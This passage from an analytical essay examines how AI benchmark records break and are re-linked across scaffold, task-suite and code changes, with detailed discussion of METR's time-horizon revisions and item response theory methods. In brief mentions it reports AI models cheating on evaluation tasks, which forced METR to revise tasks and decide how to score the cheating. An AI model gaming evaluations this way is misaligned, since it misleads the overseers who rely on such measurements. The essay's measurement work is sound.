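| MMLU to MMLU-Pro, in logits | 6 | 25% | 6% | 23 |

*Power of the two links at a 5% significance level, from Costa.*

The 6% for MMLU is barely above the test's false-alarm rate. With six models, a nonsignificant result gives little reason to assume that β is 1.

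Few benchmarks have 23 to 31 models that evaluators could rerun, and reruns are expensive. Runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost just under $2 each on average, so running 31 models once on a 500-task benchmark would cost about $28,500. Longer tasks would cost more.

Choosing the anchors well can reduce the number needed. The projections assume that additional anchors would have the same noise and spread of scores as the existing ones. The standard error of β is inversely proportional to that spread, so widely spaced anchors give more information. By the same method, if the anchors on the METR link were twice as spread out, about ten should be enough. Costa recommends choosing anchors from across the old score range and from different model families. A model that scores close to 0% or 100% under either set-up is less useful because its logit is very imprecise.

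A precise β may not be worth estimating for every purpose. If the anchors cover the whole range of the old record, evaluators can replace most scores with reruns and need the link only for the few models they can't rerun. Precision matters much more if most of the old models are no longer available.

### Linking many benchmarks at once

A pair of tests may have too few models in common for a link of its own. Joint scaling estimates the links between many benchmarks together. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the method of Ho and colleagues, which represents each score as

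score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope α_b, which is different from the α in the link function, controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is the inverse of the logit and turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

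Models tested on both benchmarks link their scales. Suppose an older benchmark has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, and two models score 50% and 73% on it. Their capabilities are then 0 and 1. On a newer benchmark, the same models score 12% and 27%, or −2 and −1 logits, so the newer benchmark has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 2. A third model that takes only the newer benchmark and scores 73% has a capability of 3, and the formula predicts that it would score 95% on the older one.

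This includes the simple link function as a special case. Taking logits of both sides of Epoch's formula gives

logit(score) = α_b·C_m − α_b·D_b

If the old and new versions of a benchmark are separate entries in the data, eliminating C_m gives a linear relation between their logit scores. The slope of this relation, β, is the new version's slope divided by the old version's slope. When the two versions have equal slopes, their logit scores differ by a constant.

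The scores alone can't determine the units, because the predictions stay the same if 1 is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and the slopes are halved. Ho and colleagues therefore set the slope of one benchmark, the reasoning test WinoGrande, to 1 and its difficulty to 0. They report that choosing a different reference benchmark made little difference to the results.

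Ho and colleagues estimate 253 free parameters from 1,324 scores, or about five scores per parameter. They leave out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because these link the benchmarks only weakly. When they repeatedly dropped a random selection of benchmarks, the estimated rate of frontier progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the trials, compared with 0.55 for the full data. This suggests that no small group of benchmarks determines the trend. This test wouldn't reveal a measurement change that raised scores on many benchmarks.

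The method assumes an S-shaped relationship between capability and scores. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% predicted held-out scores about as well, so this large dataset wasn't enough to determine which scale is right.

### A change inside one benchmark

Epoch's formula has one difficulty and one slope for each benchmark, and no term for the scaffold, budget or grader. If evaluators switch to a better scaffold but keep the benchmark's name, the formula can represent the higher scores only as greater capability or as error.

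Suppose a new scaffold adds 0.8 logits to one benchmark, and later models have scores on that benchmark and three others. If all four have equal slopes and weights and their difficulties are already fixed, the scaffold raises the later models' estimated capability by about a quarter of the shift, or 0.2 logits. If the difficulties are estimated too, the benchmark's single difficulty ends up between the values for the two scaffolds. That is too low for the older models and too high for the newer ones, so the older models look slightly worse than they were, the newer ones look slightly better, and progress looks faster than it was.

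The fit can estimate the shift if each version is entered as a separate benchmark. "SWE-bench Verified, old scaffold" and "SWE-bench Verified, new scaffold" would each have their own difficulty and slope, and models evaluated under both would link them directly. In Ho and colleagues' data, one FrontierMath label includes a date, but most benchmark names have no date or version.

Without reruns, other benchmarks can still link the two versions, though analysts may mistake a real improvement in one skill for the effect of a scaffold. If every benchmark changed its scaffold on the same day, with no reruns, separate entries for the old and new versions would split the record into two unconnected halves. The software might still produce a single curve, because some methods, such as Ho and colleagues', add a small penalty that discourages extreme parameter values. That penalty, rather than the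 data, would then determine how the halves line up.

Splitting also has drawbacks. The data contain an average of 35 scores per benchmark, and splitting a benchmark leaves fewer for each version. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark in two also effectively doubles its weight. For models with scores on both versions, an analyst can compensate by giving each score half the usual weight.

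Scaffold differences that don't follow a date, like those among the outside scores in Epoch AI's data, are harder to correct. Giving each scaffold a separate entry could leave too few models to estimate anything. According to Costa, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reduced this problem in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by controlling the scaffold and token budgets before combining results on one scale.

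Despite these problems, joint scaling has an advantage over a plain average when models have taken different tests. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found that averages became misleading when data were sparse and some tests were much harder than others, while a similar statistical model recovered the true order. But the paper acknowledges that its experiments outside language tasks used artificial data generated from the same type of statistical model. Data from real benchmarks may fit it less well.

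### Keeping the old questions fixed

If evaluators have each model's answers to individual questions, they can link tests through the questions as well as the models. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, gives each question its own difficulty and discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. The basic formula has the same form as Epoch's, with a question in place of a benchmark.

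When new questions are added, concurrent calibration estimates everything again, including the old questions and models, while fixed-parameter calibration keeps the old estimates and fits only the new questions to the existing scale. Under concurrent calibration, a model's estimated ability may change whenever somebody adds a dataset, even if nobody has retested the model, much as NOAA's corrections to old temperatures change when it reruns its algorithm.

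Habba, Itzhak and colleagues adapted the fixed method to language models in *Growing Pains*. They first estimate the properties of all the questions in one dataset from the answers of reference models. They then sort the questions into clusters and choose a typical one from each as an "anchor question". For each new dataset, they estimate the properties of its questions while holding those of the earlier anchors constant, then choose anchors from it too. A new model has to answer only the anchor questions, and the formula predicts its scores on the full datasets.

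They tested this on 395 models and six datasets from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and on 428 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU. With 100 anchor questions per dataset, the predictions were within 2 to 3 percentage points of the full scores on average. On the leaderboard, the predicted and true rankings had a correlation of 0.94 with either kind of calibration, only slightly better than the 0.91 from averaging scores on 100 randomly chosen questions. The difference was larger with 25 questions, at 0.88 compared with 0.82.

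The method's main advantage for a long record is that old scores stay fixed without retesting, but its main risk is that errors also persist. If some anchor questions leak into training data, they will be easier for new models than their fixed difficulties imply, and the method will overestimate those models' ability. A new scaffold would cause the same error unless evaluators treated it as a new version. Habba and colleagues didn't face this problem in their trial, which simulated the passage of time by adding existing datasets in random order. Those datasets contain short questions, so the results may not apply to agents working on long tasks.

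Old anchors also become less informative as models improve. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses only anchor questions on which at least one reference model succeeds between 20% and 80% of the time. It warns that these anchors may give a poor estimate for a model outside the reference group's range. For such a model, it proposes generating new questions near the model's limit and attaching them to the existing scale.

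*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, selected questions so that models available in August 2026 would score between 46.9% and 74.6%. By mid-October, only 29 of the 108 models on its public leaderboard were in that range. The paper says the calibration lasted about six weeks, but recent progress can't explain most of the mismatch, because 57 models were below the range and only 22 were above it. The selected questions still ranked models outside the original group correctly, so evaluators may be able to keep using a question's estimated difficulty after the target range is out of date.

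### Too few models for so many questions

Human exams may have thousands of candidates and a few dozen questions, whereas AI benchmarks often have thousands of questions and a few dozen models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this difference by comparing four estimation methods in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six language-model benchmarks. Traditional methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and unreliable estimates of question properties when there were few models or their abilities didn't follow a bell-shaped distribution.

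AI models often come in clusters, such as several versions from one developer, so the second condition is common. Habba and colleagues found a similar limit in real data. Their method was unstable with 25 reference models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and needed about 100, while 25 were enough on MMLU.

Discrimination is especially hard to estimate. Suppose the five best models in a group of ten answer a question correctly and the other five don't. The best-fitting curve is a vertical step between the fifth and sixth models, which implies infinite discrimination. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) prevents this by assuming in advance that extreme values are unlikely. This keeps one question that happens to split the models perfectly from dominating the results, but with so few models, the assumption may also largely determine the estimate.

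A small group of models can still give some accurate estimates. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) examined 17 language models that graded students' answers. In a test of how well the method recovered known values, the correlation between estimated and true values was at least 0.998 for the models' abilities and about 0.90 for the difficulty of the answers. Each model had graded many answers, but each answer had at most 17 grades. The typical error in difficulty was about 0.5 units. If such errors were independent, the error in their average over 100 anchor questions would be about 0.05. They wouldn't average out if the reference models shared an unusual strength or weakness.

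*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using the probability a model gave to each option, where available, which distinguishes a confident answer from a near guess. The method can combine these probabilities with right-or-wrong results from models without them. The paper cautions that estimates from tens or hundreds of models can still be much less precise than those from large human samples.

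Leaving out one model at a time is a quick way to check any of these methods. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) does this with 12 models, re-estimating the question difficulties from each set of 11. For a historical record, the quantity to recalculate each time is the offset between the old and new set-ups. If removing one model changes the offset by as much as the break itself, the anchors are too few or too unusual to support a correction.

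## What did METR's revisions do to its time-horizon trend?

In January 2026, METR replaced its first task suite, Time Horizon 1.0, with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, and changed its testing software at the same time. Costa's link between the two suites measures the combined effect of both changes. METR also ran several models on the old tasks with the new software, and a few on the new tasks with the old software, which makes it possible to estimate each effect separately.

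The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. The 102 tasks that stayed the same make up less than half of the new suite. For 26 of the revised tasks, METR changed its estimate of how long a person needs. A model's time horizon depends on these estimates, so it can change even if the model passes and fails the same tasks as before.

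The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the results for strong models more precise. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon on the old suite to 2.3 times on the new one. However, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the length of the other 26.

METR retested 14 of the 33 models that had a time horizon on the old suite. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been far from the frontier when they came out. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a substantially different scaffold.

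### Old tasks on new software

METR replaced Vivaria, its own software, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. The models also ran with different scaffolds under the two systems.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
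| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | 320 |

*50% time horizons in minutes, from METR.*

On the old tasks, the switch to Inspect changed the five models' horizons by −0.62, +0.08, −0.27, +0.43 and −0.10 doublings. The average change is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.17, so there is no visible common offset, but five models are too few to exclude one. The 95% interval for the average runs from −0.58 to +0.39 doublings, or from a fall of a third to a rise of about 30%.

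METR also compared each model's scores task by task, a more sensitive test because differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria. If the software made no difference, five independent tests at the 5% level would produce two or more significant results only about 2% of the time. METR attributes the higher scores to Vivaria's scaffold suiting these two models slightly better. Both are from OpenAI, and the three models without a significant difference are from Anthropic. With so few models this may be a coincidence, but if it isn't, adding the average offset to every score would correct OpenAI's models too little and lower Anthropic's horizons unnecessarily.

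The differences nearly disappeared on the new tasks. After the switch to Inspect, o3's horizon fell by 17% on the old tasks but rose by 3% on the new ones. GPT-4o's horizon on the new tasks still fell, from 6 minutes to 5, but METR rounded these figures to whole minutes, so the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about 30%. METR attributes most of the revision to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and a relatively small share to the software.

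The exact share depends on which of the two changes is applied first, as in the earlier token-budget example. The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 23% under Vivaria and by 53% under Inspect.

### A steeper trend from new tasks

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
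| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

*Published 50% time horizons in minutes, from METR. The new values for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 differ slightly from those in the software comparison.*

The new suite lowered the time horizons of both versions of GPT-4 and raised those of all five later models, widening the gap between the two groups. Because these changes nearly cancel, the average change across the seven models is only −0.06 doublings, and an analyst who looked only for a constant offset might wrongly conclude that the two suites were interchangeable.

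The change of software can't have caused the 35% drop for the first GPT-4. METR notes that it still used Vivaria when it ran that model on the new tasks, shortly before the model was withdrawn. The change may have contributed to the larger drop for the November version, judging by GPT-4o's result on the old tasks.

| Models released | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with old values for the earliest models |
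| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

*Doubling times of the 50% time horizon, with confidence intervals where they help the comparison, from METR.*

METR describes the change since 2023 as 20% faster progress. More precisely, the doubling time is 21% shorter, so the growth rate is 26% higher. The new doubling time of 131 days lies just inside the old confidence interval, but METR warns that this isn't a good test of whether the suites agree. The interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share many tasks, so their results should differ less.

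As a rough check, dividing the 165-day doubling time by Costa's link slope of 1.206 gives 137 days, which accounts for most of the change. The ends of his 95% interval give 162 and 119 days. The seven pairs in the table have a slightly steeper slope, about 1.26, which gives 131 days. This agreement suggests that the slightly different selection of models had little to do with the change. It doesn't confirm that progress is faster than people thought, because the same horizons determine both the link and the trend.

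The old and new suites can each give a valid rate, just as a weather station's old and new sites each have a real temperature. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them, and it considers the new suite an improvement overall. The link between the suites therefore converts one definition of the time horizon into another, and people can reasonably disagree about which definition to use.

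Five doublings would take a horizon of five hours to 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. That would take 27 months at 165 days per doubling, but less than 22 months at 131 days.

Ge and colleagues' simple sigmoid levels off at about four hours on the old suite, and GPT-5.6 Sol exceeds that limit even after conversion. METR later estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours on the new suite. Even if the new suite raised that horizon by 55%, as it did GPT-5's, the old suite would have given more than seven hours.

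### Three old models that nobody retested

The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, at 195.8 days on the old suite and 196.5 after the revision. This is weaker evidence that the long-term trend survived the revision than it appears, because METR calculated the second figure by combining the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new values for later models. METR made no adjustment where the two parts join.

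Three of the points are therefore the same in both versions, and they strongly influence the slope because they lie at the far end of the record. The two GPT-4 models, whose lower values helped steepen the trend since 2023, are much nearer the middle, where a change in one value barely changes the slope.

Suppose, as an invented example, that evaluators test one model a year for seven years and time horizons double every six months. A new suite then halves the fourth model's horizon, leaves the fifth's unchanged and raises the last two by 0.3 doublings each. The first three models are no longer available, so they keep their old values. A line fitted to the last four models steepens from 2 to 2.42 doublings a year, but a line fitted to all seven steepens only to 2.05. The difference arises mostly because lowering the fourth model's value steepens the four-model line, where it is the first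 point, but doesn't change the slope of the seven-model line, where it is the middle point.

If the first three models had been available and their horizons had also halved, the line through all seven would have risen by 2.27 doublings a year. Nobody measured those three horizons on the new suite, so it is unknown whether the long trend holds there.

Applying Costa's slope all the way back to GPT-2 would shorten METR's doubling time from 196 days to about 162. That is a long extrapolation, because the weakest model in the link had an old horizon of 5.4 minutes, and GPT-3.5's was around 30 seconds. The earliest models' horizons can also be expected to change less, because all the added tasks came from HCAST, a collection of mostly longer software tasks, while GPT-2's horizon depends on a separate set of very short tasks. The stitched figure of 196 days could be about right, but its agreement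 with the old figure is weak evidence for that.

METR found that a straight line fits the stitched series slightly less well than the old one. A stretch starting around GPT-4 would cause this, but so would ordinary noise.

### A mistake in the fitting code

The next revision required no new tests. In a March 2026 analysis of its own method, METR gives the formula it fits to each model's results:

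chance of success = σ(k(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and k that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Until 3 March 2026, its code also subtracted a penalty proportional to k², which made every curve a little too flat.

By flattening the fitted curve, the penalty had raised the time horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Suppose a strong model succeeds at 73% of four-hour tasks, which is 1 logit, and loses 1 logit each time the task length doubles. Its time horizon, the task length at which its success rate is 50%, is eight hours. If the curve passes through the same point but loses only 0.8 logits per doubling, the horizon is 9.5 hours. A weak model that succeeds at 27% of four-minute tasks has a horizon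 of two minutes on the steeper curve and 1.7 minutes on the flatter one.

Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. The effect on the long trend is probably modest. If the reduction grew steadily from zero to 20% over three years, a doubling time of 131 days would become about 136.

METR had kept the results for each task, so it could apply the correction to every model, and its current series has no break in March. Other people's charts can still have one if they mix corrected figures with the January figures above, which include the mistake. For example, comparing Opus 4.5's old value of 320 minutes with Opus 4.6's corrected value of about 12 hours would probably understate the difference between them.

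### Choices that mostly affect the newest models

Other choices in the analysis also matter most for strong models, because few tasks are hard enough to show where their success rates fall. In one check, METR counted Opus 4.6 as succeeding at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its record. The model had occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the fitted curve had to be flatter to account for those failures. Without them, the best-fitting curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

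Replacing METR's curve with a reasonable alternative lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. One alternative, which uses the same steepness for all models, predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than any other curve METR tried.

A few tasks can change a model's horizon just as much. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out reduces Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons change by no more than 5 to 10%. The difference comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on four of them, and its success rate on one rose from 0% to 100%. Contamination could produce this pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR suspects that the result mainly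 reflects how much a few tasks can influence a horizon near the upper end of the suite's task lengths.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model sits above the earlier trend line, but Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the expanded suite as nearly saturated. By June, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating.

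Errors that mostly affect the newest models don't average out, and they act like gradual drift. If an overestimate grows steadily until correcting it would lower the newest horizon by 35%, the correction lengthens a doubling time of 131 days, measured over three years, to about 141 days. Over a single year, the same correction lengthens a doubling time of 89 days to 104. Claims about the latest year are therefore much more sensitive to such errors than claims about the long-term trend.

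### How long people take

The time-horizon scale depends on how long tasks take humans, and these times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its own estimates for tasks without a successful timed attempt fall within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are likely to be overestimated, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if the error made it seem longer. This inflates the horizons of models near the top of the suite. METR's rough correction would reduce leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. The correction makes little difference to models before Opus 4.5.

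*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allows for failed human attempts and uncertainty in task times. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves are much less secure. Counting failed human attempts raises them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

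The trend is more secure than the levels because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor shifts the whole record equally and leaves the slope unchanged. An error that grows with task length would still change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests one possible cause of such an error, that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, but this can't be tested with the public data. In that case, the long tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than METR's figures suggest, and progress would have been faster than the published trend.

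Human completion times might not form an even scale of difficulty for AI, even if they were measured exactly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time increases. In the new estimates, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises at a nearly constant rate elsewhere. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

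Leading models crossed the flat part of the scale between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 had one of about 40 minutes, by Lee's figures. The scale may account for some of the rapid growth in those years, but it can't explain rapid growth since then. It might also help explain why the GPT-4 models' estimated horizons changed so much between METR's suites, since a small change in measured ability on the flat part corresponds to a large change in task length.

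### Tasks that need judgement

METR's next update came on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's evidence on public models' abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. It finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

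Longer tasks should have little effect on the horizons of old models. GPT-4's curve already predicts that it will fail a 50-hour task, so a failure adds almost no information. The same task is more informative for a model such as Opus 4.6, because the January suite had nothing longer than 30 hours. Better measurements can therefore raise or lower the recent part of the trend while barely changing the early part. An overlap run like January's would show how much of any change in the doubling time comes from the new tasks.

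Open-ended tasks cause a different problem, because they need human graders and may involve different skills. In one of the new tasks, models design an AI evaluation and METR's researchers score it. Newsroom America reports that the researchers did not consider any of the designs useful, although the best recent models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and older models would make poor anchors because most of them would fail completely. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

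Newsroom America also says OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite, which are easier to check. People disagree about what this gap means for automated research. A constant gap would mean that models reach a given level later but improve at the same rate, while a widening gap would mean that METR's trend exaggerates progress on real work.

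The same news summary gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original plot, but METR's original dataset gave seven months for 2019 to 2025. Four months is much closer to the 131 days that METR obtained in January 2026, using different tasks and only models released since 2023.

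## How can an adjustment create or erase a capability trend?

METR's estimate of the rate of progress since 2023 rose by about a quarter when it switched to a new task suite, although the models had not changed. Correcting for such a revision can distort a trend as much as ignoring it. A correction can go wrong in at least eight ways, several of which produce a record that looks smoother than the original or agrees better with other records. The numerical examples in this section are invented unless a source is cited, and their scores are in logits unless shown as percentages.

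### Removing real progress

In December 2017, analysts at NOAA noticed that Utqiaġvik, on the northern coast of Alaska, was missing from their monthly temperature data. Arndt (2017), in *Alaskan North Slope climate change just outran one of our tools*, explains that the pairwise algorithm had flagged the station's last 16 months as an artificial shift. But the warming was real, because sea ice near the station had retreated and exposed warmer water. Octobers in 2000–17 averaged 7.8°F (4.3°C) warmer than those in 1979–99. Utqiaġvik has few neighbouring stations, so the algorithm had little evidence that the change was natural. NOAA left the 16 months out, which made northern Alaska look slightly cooler than it was.

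An adjustment could also erase most of the trend in Benchmark B from the earlier example of ten models. The benchmark's scores jump after model 4 because the models improved. An analyst who wrongly attributes the jump to a new scaffold and subtracts it will cut the trend from 0.26 to 0.04 logits per model.

Adjustment can also flatten steady progress. Suppose scores rise in a straight line, a test for a change of level flags a break in the middle, and the analyst shifts the two halves to the same average. Each half still rises, but a line fitted to the whole record has a quarter of the true slope. In general, cutting a record of length T into K equal pieces and shifting them to the same average leaves 1/K² of the slope. This is because the denominator in the least-squares formula is T³/12, while each of the K pieces adds (T/K)³/12 times the true slope to the numerator.

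Lund and colleagues found four downward steps in the September area of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021. All four disappeared when they allowed for a steady decline, estimated at 50,000 square kilometres a year. If the steps had been evenly spaced, removing them as measurement errors would have left only a twenty-fifth of the decline.

Evaluators can also blame their software for something the model does. *Position* (2026), a paper on how evaluation scores go out of date, describes a test of AI research skills in which scores kept stopping at 90.5% of the best known result. The tested model kept choosing the same component for its solutions, which limited the score, but the test's developers suspected the scaffold. Correcting for the supposed fault would have given the model credit for a better choice it never made.

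An adjustment that removes a real rise in scores always makes progress look slower. Rerunning a model from before the rise under the current set-up can expose the mistake, because its score should hardly change if the method of measuring stayed the same.

### Errors in a chain of links

Even when a break is real, an error in its estimated offset changes the trend's slope as much as an uncorrected break of the same size would. If the true offset is 0.7 logits and the analyst removes only 0.6, a 0.1-logit step remains in the record. That step adds 0.05 logits a year to the slope if it falls in the middle of a three-year record.

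A record with several breaks needs a link at each one. If k links have independent errors, each with standard error s, their variances add, so their combined standard error between the first and last stretches of the record is s√k.

| Number of links | Error between first and last stretches | Error in the fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

*Standard errors in logits and in logits per year, for a three-year record with evenly spaced breaks and a standard error of 0.1 logits per link.*

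*ClawProBench* (2026), a test of agents on workplace tasks, compared four releases of the scaffold OpenClaw from March to June 2026. Changing the release moved scores by about as much as the largest gap between models under the same release, roughly 0.041 on the benchmark's scale. A chain connecting monthly releases over three years would need 35 links, and its error would be almost six times that of a single link.

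*Position* reports that its evaluators revised their results format 13 times in five weeks. A new format doesn't necessarily change the scores, but the paper warns that without version labels, analysis software can silently combine incompatible results. Analysts then wouldn't know where the record needed a link.

Independent errors can make progress look faster or slower, but they partly cancel, whereas errors with a common cause don't. If every link is 0.1 logits too low because the evaluators always use the same unsuitable anchor models, nine links will be wrong by 0.9 logits in total, instead of the roughly 0.3 that is typical for independent errors of that size.

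Running one early model directly under the newest set-up tests the whole chain. Suppose three links add up to 0.9 logits, but the direct comparison gives 0.5. If the four estimates are independent and each has a standard error of 0.1, the difference between the sum and the direct comparison has a standard error of 0.2. The observed difference of 0.4 is twice that, which is a good reason to check the links again.

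### Ten points at the middle and at the top

Suppose a new scaffold raises a model's score from 50% to 60%, a gain of 0.405 logits. If the scaffold helps every model equally in logits, a model at 90% will gain only about three points. Subtracting ten points from both models' new scores would therefore be correct for the first but would put the second about seven points too low.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
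|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score under the old scaffold | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Recorded score | 30% | 50% | 78% | 93% |
| After subtracting ten points | 30% | 50% | 68% | 83% |
| After subtracting 0.405 logits | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

*Four successive models, with a new scaffold from model 3 onwards.*

Under the old scaffold, each model would have improved on the last by 20 points. After the ten-point correction, the gains are 20, 18 and 15 points, so progress appears to be slowing. The correction can also be too small. If evaluators measured the offset on a model scoring 90%, they would subtract only three points from every later score. Model 3's corrected score would then be about 75%, which is too high.

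The ceiling at 100% can also distort comparisons between tasks. In METR's data, recent progress seems to have shifted towards harder tasks. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced most of this shift with a statistical model in which a single ability rises and nothing else changes. Models that already solve nearly all the easy tasks have little room to improve on them, so their gains show up mainly on hard ones.

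Meng and colleagues did find a smaller effect that the ceiling couldn't explain. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, models released since September 2024 did about 0.40 logits better on hard problems than their results on easier ones predicted. This raised their success rate on the hard problems from roughly 18% to 25%. The same gain would add ten percentage points to a success rate of 50%.

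Fithian found that equal multiples of task length aren't equally hard for AI, so converting time horizons to doublings doesn't fully solve the problem of scale. A scaffold that doubles a 10-minute horizon may lengthen a 5-hour horizon by a much smaller factor, and halving both would then overcorrect the second.

A corrected score below 0% or above 100% is an obvious sign of a problem, but most errors from using the wrong scale are harder to spot. Making the correction once in percentages and once in logits shows whether the choice of scale affects the trend. If the two trends differ, the analyst needs some anchor models with middling scores and some with high scores to find out which scale fits better.

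### When stronger models gain more

Working in logits doesn't help if the new set-up raises some models' scores more than others'. Suppose four models, released a year apart, would score −1, 0, 1 and 2 logits under the old scaffold, and the new scaffold adds 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1. Evaluators switch scaffolds after the second model, so the recorded scores are −1, 0, 1.8 and 3.1. They rerun the first two models on the new scaffold, find an average gain of 0.35, and subtract it from the two later scores. The corrected trend is 1.27 logits a year, compared with 1.0 under the old scaffold.

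Adding 0.35 to the two old scores also gives a trend of 1.27, but on the new scale that is almost right, because the trend would have been 1.30 if all four models had run under the new scaffold. The direction of the conversion matters because the anchors resemble the old models, not the new ones. If the scaffold had helped weak models more, subtracting the old models' average gain from the later scores would have made progress look too slow.

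Real scaffolds don't always favour stronger models in such an orderly way. *ClawProBench* tested four models under three scaffolds on the same 68 scenarios. Kimi and GLM scored highest under NanoClaw, Qwen scored highest under IronClaw, and DeepSeek did almost equally well under NanoClaw and OpenClaw. An average offset between two of these scaffolds would be wrong for most of the models.

An offset of zero can also be misleading. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that scaffolds differ more than models do in which tasks they favour. A new scaffold can therefore raise scores on some tasks and lower them on others without changing the total. If the maintainers later remove some of those tasks, the gains and losses may no longer cancel, and the record will show a break that was not visible in the original comparison.

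Plotting each anchor model's gain against its old score will often show that strong models gain more, but estimating the pattern takes many anchors. Meng and colleagues had 66 models and still couldn't reliably separate a general stretch of the scale on hard problems from an extra gain for recent models. When they estimated both at once, the extra gain could be positive or negative depending on where the calculation started. They fixed the stretch at several plausible values instead and reported the extra gain for each. Analysts with a handful of anchors can do the same with β in the link function and check whether the trend persists.

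### Models that nobody can rerun

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) was meant to compare models from Claude 3 to Claude 4.5, but Claude 3 was no longer available through Anthropic's API. METR also had to leave out some withdrawn models when it changed its task suite. Correcting the missing models' scores requires assuming that they would have responded like the models that remain.

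Suppose five models, one from each year, scored −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 logits under the old scaffold. Only the last three are still available, and each gains 0.8 under the new one. Adding 0.8 to the two missing models as well gives a trend of 1.0 logit a year. But the missing models might have gained nothing because they couldn't use the new tools, in which case the trend would be 1.24. Or the new scaffold might have made up for their weaknesses and added 1.4, in which case the trend would be 0.82. We can't tell which is right from the three available models.

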